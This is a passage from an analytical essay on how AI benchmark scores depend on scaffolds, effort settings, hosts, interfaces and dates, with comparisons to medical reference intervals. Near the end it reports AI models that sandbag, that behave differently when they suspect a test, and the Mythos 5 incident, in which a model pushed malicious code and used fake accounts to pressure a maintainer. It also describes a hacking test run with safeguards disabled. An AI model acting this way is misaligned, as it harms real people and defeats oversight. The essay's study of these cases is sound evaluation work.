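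The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. ReAct also had a different web tool, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the scaffold's effect. Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a scaffold that forced them to plan may have helped more than it normally would.

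*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found much smaller effects. It compared METR's general scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

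These results count against the idea that a developer's own product always gets much better results from its model, though they don't prove that the scaffolds are equivalent. METR suggests that the products did no better because their makers designed them for use with a human who checks in. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

### Published scores with mixed settings

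Published comparisons often combine scores from different effort settings. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% of the time at high effort. Much of this large gap probably reflects the models themselves, but nobody can tell from these figures how much comes from effort. Developers also choose their own effort labels, so "high" for one model could involve more reasoning than "maximum" for another.

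Tools cause the same problem. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. McFadyen and colleagues gave their models no tools on that benchmark, removed the multiple-choice questions and allowed repeated answers. They warn readers not to compare their scores directly with published ones.

Evaluators may also put more work into some models than others. Starace notes that METR, according to its main paper on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less work on the rest.

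One solution is to use each model's best result. Epoch AI does this in its index of general capability, taking the highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and providers. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it favours models that evaluators have tested more often. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of five runs with the same expected score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while a single run has no such bias.

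### A hacking test and its conditions

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a success as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

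With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78% (0.78^12 is about 0.05). That figure applies only to this setup, in which several conditions helped the models:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the result doesn't describe the public version.
- Nobody was defending the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would escape detection.
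- A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.

Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which left fewer ways in but less to search. We can't add these effects up into a corrected score. In the next version, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. In effect, it will report two configurations instead of correcting for the difference.

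GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes prove that it can break into this network under these conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't rule out that it could too. Thesis9 notes that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Why danger assessments need an upper estimate

The main objection to using reference intervals for dangerous capabilities is that they describe typical scores, while a danger assessment should estimate what a model could do for a user who gets the most out of it.

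Suppose a developer's decision limit for hacking is a time horizon of eight hours. By AISI's estimates, the best models would be well below this limit with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million. A separate reference interval for the larger budget would not help, because a horizon of 14 hours could be normal for leading models and still be above the limit.

Government testers already aim for an upper estimate of what a model can do. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared American models with China's Kimi K3, it disabled safeguards on the closed American models to measure "maximal capabilities".

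But no test can establish a true maximum. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks. Even if the score levels off, that may only mean the scaffold has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

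Evaluators therefore have to decide whose best effort they want to estimate. Almost any criminal could afford $168, but a billion tokens on every task may be realistic only for a well-funded group. As prices fall, more people will afford the larger budgets, so a danger assessment can become out of date even if the model doesn't change.

### What a range at fixed effort can still show

Supporters of reference intervals can reply that an evaluator still needs a way to check whether the elicitation worked. If similar models score between 50% and 80% with a certain scaffold and budget, and a new model scores 30%, the evaluator should look for a fault before concluding that the new model is weak.

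Epoch AI found a fault of this kind when it tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. Through one provider, the model performed the same at all three levels because an intermediary service had failed to pass on the effort setting. A tester who ran only the "high" setting could have published a mislabeled score, but one who knew how much the score normally rises with effort would have noticed the error.

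A low score could also mean that the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. A score below the reference interval for a fixed level of effort can be a reason to suspect sandbagging, but doesn't prove it is happening. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so a few surprising failures are to be expected. A very capable model could also hold back just enough to get an average score, which would fall within the reference interval and look normal.

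Evaluators therefore need evidence beyond the scores. When METR judged the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also read the model's written reasoning and relied on information from OpenAI about the model's training, elicitation and expected capabilities.

### Stimulation tests in medicine

Medicine also tests what the body can do when pushed. The adrenal glands make the hormone cortisol, but a morning blood sample often can't show whether they work properly. Doctors therefore inject ACTH, the hormone that triggers cortisol production, and measure the response.

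Okutan, Jørgensen and colleagues (2024) tested 50 healthy men and 50 healthy women in *Determination of cortisol cut-off limits and steroid dynamics*. Everyone fasted overnight, rested for 15 minutes and received 250 micrograms of ACTH between 8 and 10 a.m. while lying down. The researchers took blood before the injection and 30 and 60 minutes after it, then measured the samples with three laboratory methods. The table gives the reference intervals in nmol/L.

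| Method | At rest | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes | Cut-off at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antibody test | 248–754 | 586–933 | 672–1,080 | 574 |
| Newer antibody test | 185–562 | 435–710 | 495–814 | 426 |
| Mass spectrometry | 169–575 | 426–709 | 479–783 | 411 |

With the newer antibody test, a cortisol reading of 300 is normal at rest but clearly low after the injection. Cortisol is still rising after half an hour, so a reading of 450 passes at 30 minutes but fails at 60, where the cut-off is 485. An AI score may likewise still be rising when the budget runs out. Doctors can use the test without waiting for the highest possible reading because they fix the dose and the time, and know how healthy people respond under the same conditions.

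The cut-offs also depend on the laboratory method. The traditional cut-off is 500 nmol/L, or about 18 µg/dL. *ACTH Stimulation Test for the Diagnosis of Secondary Adrenal Insufficiency* traces it to older antibody tests that read too high because they also reacted to other steroids. Okutan and colleagues' cut-offs for the two newer methods are about 15 µg/dL. Other studies of newer antibody tests have proposed cut-offs between about 13 and 17 µg/dL. The laboratory in the case report *Development and Resolution of Secondary Adrenal Insufficiency after an Intra-Articular Steroid Injection* lowered its cut-off from 18 to 13.5 µg/dL when it changed methods.

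Keeping the old limit with a new method would cause many false alarms. From Okutan and colleagues' intervals, we estimate that 15–20% of healthy people would fall below 500 nmol/L at 30 minutes with the newer antibody test, compared with fewer than 0.2% with the older one. At 60 minutes, about 3% would still fall below it with the newer test. *Assay-Specific Diagnostic Thresholds for Adrenal Insufficiency* reports that a major guideline still gives the limit as 18 µg/dL, though the guideline notes that the limit depends on the method.

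AI evaluators could copy the fixed protocol by stating the budget, scaffold and number of attempts, and by setting a separate range for each level of effort. Like doctors, they could use the lower end of the range to detect a suspiciously weak response. But they could not use the upper end to decide when a model is dangerous, because the other AI models whose hacking scores set the range may all be dangerous too. Okutan and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their cut-offs on healthy people, who make enough cortisol.

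## Observations of deployed models over time and across settings

The experiments so far compared methods that a tester chose. Once a model is in public use, its scores can also change for reasons outside the tester's control. The provider may update the model or the software around it, another company may host a modified copy, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Scores might also vary with the time of day, as body temperature does.

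### One physics question every three hours

For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They used the August 2024 version of the model throughout and never changed the prompt or settings. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, asked which of four statements about two batteries and two bulbs were correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly, so each answer scored between 0 and 1.

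The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Scores did not drift up or down over the three months, but Tschisgale and Wulff reported a periodic pattern. They estimate that it accounts for about 20% of the variance in the session averages and moves the score by up to 14% of the scale.

They found it with Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. A model that did worse every afternoon, for example, would produce a strong 24-hour wave. To decide which waves were stronger than chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the order of the sessions 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm, and repeated the analysis on each shuffled series. They counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than the wave of the same length in 95% of the shuffled series.

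Six waves passed, and each moved the score by about 0.015 in either direction. The 14% figure is the distance between the highest and lowest points of all six combined, so two sessions would usually differ by less.

### Whether the rhythm is real

None of the six waves has a length of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by proposing a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which can produce waves shorter and longer than 24 hours. The table compares the waves they found with the ones this explanation predicts.

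| Wave found | Proposed source | Predicted length |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | Weekly rhythm | 7 days |
| 5.5 days | Weekly rhythm, blurred by the analysis | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | Daily rhythm that changes over the week | 28.0 hours |
| 21.0 hours | Daily rhythm that changes over the week | 21.0 hours |
| 9.6 hours | Half-day wave that changes over the week | 11.2 or 12.9 hours |
| 8.6 hours | Eight-hour wave that changes over the week | 7.6 or 8.4 hours |

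The 21-hour wave is close to its predicted period, but the 30.9-hour wave is not, which the researchers attribute to the limited resolution of the analysis. The paper gives 10.6 or 9.2 hours as the prediction for the 9.6-hour wave, but its formula gives the figures in the table, which are much further from 9.6 hours. The missing 24-hour wave is also hard to explain, because a daily rhythm that was merely weaker at weekends would produce a 24-hour wave at least as strong as the waves on either side of it.

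Chance could explain most of the result. The analysis tested about 87 wave lengths, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, so about four would pass in a series with no rhythm. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about a quarter of the time. Together, the six waves account for 20% of the variance, so four chance waves of the same strength would seem to explain about 14%.

The total variance also suggests that there is little or no rhythm. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.26 and differ only by chance, averages of ten should have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The actual variance, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.0069. If a rhythm accounted for a fifth of the variance, it should have been about 0.0083. The data therefore fit a model with no rhythm, though they can't rule out a small rhythm.

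Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers might use less accurate processing that takes less compute when their servers are busy, but the study did not measure server load. They propose a good test, which is to run a model on a private computer where no other users compete for capacity. The rhythm should disappear there if load causes it. Until someone repeats the study with more questions and newer models, there is no case for giving AI scores a separate interval for each time of day.

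The researchers also advise testers to spread their runs evenly over at least a week. This is sensible for important tests because it takes little extra effort and protects against other temporary problems.

### How large a change has to be

A tester who compares two sessions needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. The reference change value, worked out earlier for body temperature, gives this limit:

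reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation of one result

The √2 is there because both results vary. In medicine, the standard deviation includes measurement error and the ordinary variation within a person.

In the physics study, one answer has a standard deviation of 0.26, so the average of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.26/√10, or 0.082. The reference change value is 1.96 × √2 × 0.082, or about 0.23. If the model averaged 0.60 in one session and 0.80 in the next, the tester could not conclude that anything had changed. The full swing of 0.14 that Tschisgale and Wulff report would also be too small to detect from two sessions.

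| Answers in each session | Reference change value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 27 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 210 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

Halving the reference change value takes four times as many answers. The value also applies only to a single planned comparison. Comparing each session in the physics study with the next would produce about 690 differences, and about 35 of them would exceed 0.23 by chance.

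A tester can calculate a reference change value from repeated runs of one model, without the reference population that a reference interval requires. The reference change value is therefore better for checking whether a deployed model has changed.

### Daily checks of other models

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on about 100 short tasks, such as identifying birds, decoding words and reading transit maps. They ran the tests at 2 a.m. from 17 to 31 August 2026, daily for most models and less often for the expensive ones. Scores rose and fell from day to day, but no model showed a consistent trend.

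The daily changes were large enough to alter the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. Their averages over the period were 73% and 72%, and each model attempted each task only once per run. If a model had a 73% chance of passing every task, the reference change value would be about 12 points. The real value is probably lower, since models passed nearly all the bird tests and failed nearly all the bookshelf tests. Even so, models one point apart should often swap places by chance.

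The benchmark also had a five-minute time limit, which Kimi K2.6 exceeded on 8% of tasks. Each timeout counted as a failure, so a slow server could lower a model's score without making its answers worse. Because the tests always ran at the same hour, they can't show whether scores vary with the time of day.

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) did find that response speed varied with the day. In *Agents of Discovery*, they had a team of AI agents built on GPT-4.1 look for signs of a new particle in simulated collision data, and repeated the task over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average results stayed fairly stable.

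This is weak evidence that busy servers don't lower quality, because the check was small. With 16 runs a day, the average would have to change by about 0.7 standard deviations between two days to exceed the reference change value. On two of the weekdays, four or five runs failed, leaving even fewer results.

### Changes made by providers

The evidence is better for sudden changes that follow an update or a fault. In an early example, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, as Cummins-Mburu and colleagues recount. Testers can now often avoid this problem by requesting a dated version of a model, as Tschisgale and Wulff did.

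A dated version does not protect against faults in the provider's systems. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record, describes two bugs that lowered the quality of some answers:

- One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and grew worse from 29 August.
- The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

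Anthropic later counted three bugs. According to InfoQ (2025), users' complaints looked at first like normal variation, and a bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If each affected answer had scored 20 points lower, the model's average would have fallen by only about 3 points. A small daily test would have missed a drop that small, even though some users were getting much worse answers.

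Anthropic denies ever intentionally lowering quality because of demand. That counts against the server-load hypothesis for its own models, but not for OpenAI's.

In 2026 the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, fell while the underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
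- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which it withdrew four days later.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to keep replies short passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a tester may need up to about 1,800 answers in each session for a 3-point drop to exceed the reference change value.

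The three changes did not affect developers who sent prompts directly to the models. A tester who sent prompts this way every day would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code got worse results. A reference interval for "Claude Opus 4.6" would therefore not have been enough to judge Claude Code, even if the tester had kept it up to date.

The effects of some model changes are hard to tell from chance variation in scores, even when the provider announces the changes. OpenAI said on 29 July 2026 that it had altered GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier trial of GardenBench, the model's score had peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and fallen the next day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may explain the fall, but scores usually drop after an unusually high result even when the model hasn't changed.

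In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes in a model by repeatedly asking it for a single token and recording the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. A shift in the average probabilities can reveal a change as small as one extra training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many services do not disclose these probabilities.

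*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. It uses prompts on which a tiny change in the model can greatly alter which token it outputs. The researchers tried it on 131 services that ran 78 models. A tester could use either method to decide when to repeat the full benchmark, but neither measures whether the model got better or worse.

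Thermometry is a poor comparison for provider-side changes, because body temperature follows a daily cycle that doctors can learn and allow for, while updates and faults come at irregular dates and affect different models. Testers should therefore publish the date of every score and recheck a baseline after a known change.

### The same model on different hosts

An open-weight model's internal numbers are public, so anyone can run it, and many companies offer the same model under the same name. Some companies store the numbers at lower precision to save memory and money, which can change the model's answers.

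*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared hosts of popular open-weight models and found that the hosts differed in speed and in how much text they accept. The developer's own service was not always the fastest. These differences can affect scores directly, because a slow host may exceed a benchmark's time limit and a long document may not fit on a host that accepts less text. Knowing the model's name was also not enough to detect Epoch AI's problem with gpt-oss-120b, where a service failed to pass on the effort setting.

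*Forty Questions* (2026) describes an inexpensive way to check a model's host. The researchers asked each service 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and compared its answers with those that other hosts of the same model gave that day. They then shuffled the answers between hosts to see how large a difference chance would produce. The audit scored 96 services running 13 models. Prices for a single model differed by up to thirty times between services. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20.

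This kind of check could help testers decide which hosts can share a reference interval. If a host's answers match those of its peers, testers could provisionally use the same interval, although one-word answers may not reveal problems with long tasks. If the answers differ, testers should first look for a faulty or mislabelled service, because giving the host its own interval would make a fault seem normal.

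### Developer interface and web interface

Most benchmark scores come from testing a model through its application programming interface (API), which developers' software uses to send it prompts. Most people use a chat website or app instead, where the provider may add hidden instructions, tools and filters.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the API and chatbot routes for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks between March and May 2026 and repeated every question five times. They sent each question by both routes within seconds so that they would not mistake a change over time for a difference between routes. They opened a new chat each time and switched off memory and web search, except that Gemini's web search can't be switched off, so they told the model not to use it.

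All seven systems scored higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points, but the size and direction of the gap varied between models and benchmarks. In the five systems for which the researchers could also test hidden instructions, the average absolute difference between the two routes was 6.5 points.

The route sometimes changed which of two models came out ahead.

| Benchmark | Model | API | Web interface |
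|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Common sense | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Common sense | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Some of these leads are small enough to be chance, and rankings changed most where models had similar scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven models scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. An API score can therefore distinguish a strong chatbot from a weak one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

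The largest gap was on sycophancy, which also produced the clearest interactions in Gringras's experiments. Wang and colleagues used pairs of posts that describe a personal dispute from opposite moral positions, and counted a model as sycophantic if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat product, so a developer who tested only the API would have underestimated sycophancy in the chat product.

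The researchers then tried to reproduce the web results through the API. Adding hidden instructions that had circulated online made answers vary between runs about as much as they did on the web, but the average difference in scores only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness of the output did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort had a modest effect in only one case.

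Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the web interface ran the same model, so some of the gap may come from different versions. The cause matters little to someone choosing a chatbot. Chat products need a baseline from the web interface, because API scores do not reliably predict results there. That baseline would be hard to build, since websites limit the number of questions and their terms may forbid automated testing.

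The same issue led to a dispute before the US midterm elections. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

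Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a voter would normally use the website. But a difference in safeguards does not prove a difference in accuracy, and all three Claude models in Wang and colleagues' study did worse on average on the web. That study ran without web search, which could matter a great deal for questions about current voting rules, so it can't settle the dispute.

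The strength of the nonprofit's reply depends on the size of its web test. If it asked 100 questions by each route and a third of the answers were wrong, the reference change value would be about 13 points, so the web interface could be considerably better or worse without the test detecting it. Only an equivalence test with enough questions, like the one Gringras used for scaffolds, could show that the two routes give equivalent scores.

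### Models that suspect a test

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

A baseline from such tests may not describe everyday use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the misbehaviour rate in testing will be about 1.2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of everyday tasks, the rate there will be 4.6%. A range from the test would be misleading for everyday use, as a blood-pressure range from clinic visits can be for readings at home.

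Adding more models to the reference population would not solve this problem if they were all suspicious too. The interval would become more precise, but it would still describe how models behave when they are suspicious.

AISI's finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in tests. A model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, and even a model that believes it may not act differently. The finding also does not include how often Mythos 5.2 considers this possibility in ordinary use. If it did so just as often there, its test results might be a good guide to its ordinary behavior.

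Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to influence a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. The 43% does not show that AISI's 96% was too high, because the two figures come from different tests and AISI counted any case in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

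cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the model's choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that, nobody can adjust a safety score for the model's suspicion. The differences between models also make a single correction for all of them unlikely to work.

Suspicion may even make behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5, an earlier model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

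Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that belief made it more willing to attack, the model would behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. But the belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

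Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The answer matters for a baseline because better training should also improve everyday behaviour, while awareness of being tested might not.

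Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones and could do so again outside a test. Good behaviour is less informative when the model suspects a test, because that suspicion may be the only reason it behaved well.

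## Whether existing AI models can serve as a reference population

A reference interval describes a population, and it isn't obvious that AI models form one that testers can sample. Testers could find the usual minimum of 120 reference individuals if any model counted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 349 open models on a leaderboard. But a developer who wants to know whether a new leading model is unusual has to compare it with other leading models, and only a few companies make those.

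Some companies also keep their models out of published tests. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a results page from a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, lists systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia whose makers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. If developers withhold the models they expect to do badly, a reference interval built from the rest will overstate normal performance.

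### Models that resemble one another

A sample of 120 people from 30 families is less informative than a sample of 120 strangers, because relatives tend to be alike. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of subjects, m is the number in each family and r is the correlation between members of a family. If 120 models came from 30 families of four, and scores within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would reveal as much about the average score as 48 unrelated models. A tester would need 300 such models to match 120 unrelated ones.

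Developers often train a new model from the weights of an older one, so models have families. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) tests methods for predicting the benchmark results of models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B. Predictions from a method that used lineage had a correlation of 0.72 with the models' actual overall results, compared with 0.46 for the next best method. *Spanner* (2026), a study of how to detect parentage from models' weights, accounts for these family relationships by resampling 34 whole lineages, instead of individual pairs of models, to calculate confidence intervals. An AI tester could likewise count lineages instead of models.

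Models from different companies also resemble one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers on one set of questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The figure was higher for pairs from the same company and for more accurate pairs, so leading models may be especially alike. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A tester could compare wrong answers in this way to find near-duplicates before building a sample.

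*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on classifying the relationship between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the figure to 1.9. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17. The correlations between pairs of models would predict only about eight such problems, though mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the 17.

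Kohli and Chen measured whether models fail on the same questions, but a reference interval depends on how the models' total scores vary. Their results therefore do not mean that nine models count as only two reference individuals. Pupils who sit the same exam also tend to miss the same hard questions, and an examiner can still use their marks to set a normal range.

Shared errors suggest that AI models are alike because they are made in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as explanations. A reference interval built from such models would describe how models are currently made, so a model built differently could fall outside it without being faulty.

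### An example with six models

The experiment by Aali and colleagues illustrates how the clinical rules work on a small sample of models. In the table, their six models serve as the reference sample under two prompts, and each model's value is its average over seven benchmarks.

| | Standard prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Standard deviation | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Interval (average ± 1.96 standard deviations) | 45.3–75.7% | 57.0–75.3% |

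The upper limits are almost the same, but the lower limits differ by 12 points. A score of 50% would be ordinary with the standard prompt but unusually low with chain of thought. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1.66, above the Harris–Boyd limit of 1.5, so the two methods should have separate intervals under that rule.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The high ratio depends on Qwen3 4B, the smallest and weakest of them. Without it, the standard deviations are 5.1 and 3.5, and the ratio falls to 1.49, just below the limit. Two separate samples of six from the same normal distribution would have standard deviations that differ by a factor of more than 1.5 about 40% of the time.

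The rule for comparing averages also fails here, because Harris and Boyd's formula gives a critical value that is high for large samples but far too low for small ones. With six models per group, the critical value is 3 × √(6/120), or 0.67, and z is 1.53. The interval would therefore be split, although an ordinary significance test for two separate groups requires a z of 1.96.

The same six models took both tests, so the second set of scores adds no information about other models. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation under the standard prompt would run from 4.8 to 19.0, so the lower limit of the reference interval could be anywhere from about 23% to 51%.

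A tester who can't find more models could instead run one model hundreds of times, or with hundreds of prompts. This produces a precise interval, but only for that model. Aali and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 64.8% a margin of error of 3.3 points. If a tester used 61.5–68.1% as the normal range for all models, the other five would all be classed as abnormal. Repeated runs can show whether Claude has changed, which is the purpose of a reference change value, but not whether Claude is unusual compared with other models.

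For a small group such as this year's leading models, a tester could evaluate every model and publish all the scores. Readers could then see where a new model ranks, such as third of 12, without needing a percentile estimate. The ranking would not show how the model compares with future models.

### How quickly a baseline goes out of date

AI models also improve so quickly that a reference interval can become outdated within months. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026.

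Human body temperature has changed too, but far more slowly. Protsiv and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it had fallen in the United States by about 0.03 °C per decade of birth since the nineteenth century. We can compare the two rates by how long each population takes to move by 0.387 standard deviations, the difference at which the Harris–Boyd rule calls for separate intervals. Oral temperature has a standard deviation of 0.42 °C, so it would need to move by 0.16 °C, which would take about 54 years. If comparable AI models all improved as fast as the best one, they would take a little over three months with a standard deviation of 10 points on the index, or less than seven months with a standard deviation of 20 points.

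This estimate applies only to capability. Nobody has an equivalent index for sycophancy or bias, so an interval for a safety score could become outdated faster or more slowly than one for capability.

Updating the reference models keeps a baseline current but changes the meaning of every score based on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scale on which a weaker reference model scores 0 and a stronger one scores 1. During development, the team replaced the stronger reference with better models. Suppose the two references scored 50% and 70% on a benchmark. A model that scored 65% would get 0.75 on the scale. If a new stronger reference scored 80%, the same model would drop to 0.50. The team therefore warns that combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

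The simplest remedy is to date each interval and keep the old ones, so that readers can compare a model with others of its time. A tester with enough data could also fit a curve of expected scores by release date, as a laboratory might use a limit that varies smoothly with a patient's age. A new model could then score far above the old average but be normal for its date. Both methods require testers to keep the configuration fixed for years, and testers can't retest closed models that developers have withdrawn.

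Another option is to compare models with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recommends this because a standard based on existing models shifts as quickly as AI improves. Human norms would change slowly, but they wouldn't show how a model compares with other models. A new model could be better than nearly everyone at mathematics and still be unusually weak compared with other new models.

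### Typical and acceptable scores

Even a large, stable population of models could be a poor standard if most of its members behaved badly. In Gringras's main experiment, only 33.8% of answers on the sycophancy benchmark were non-sycophantic with direct access. Only five of the six models had usable results on this benchmark, and the standard deviation of their scores, 14.4 points, gives an interval of roughly 6% to 62%. By that standard, a model that gave sycophantic answers 90% of the time would be normal, while one that avoided them 70% of the time would be abnormal, even though it would be the best of the group.

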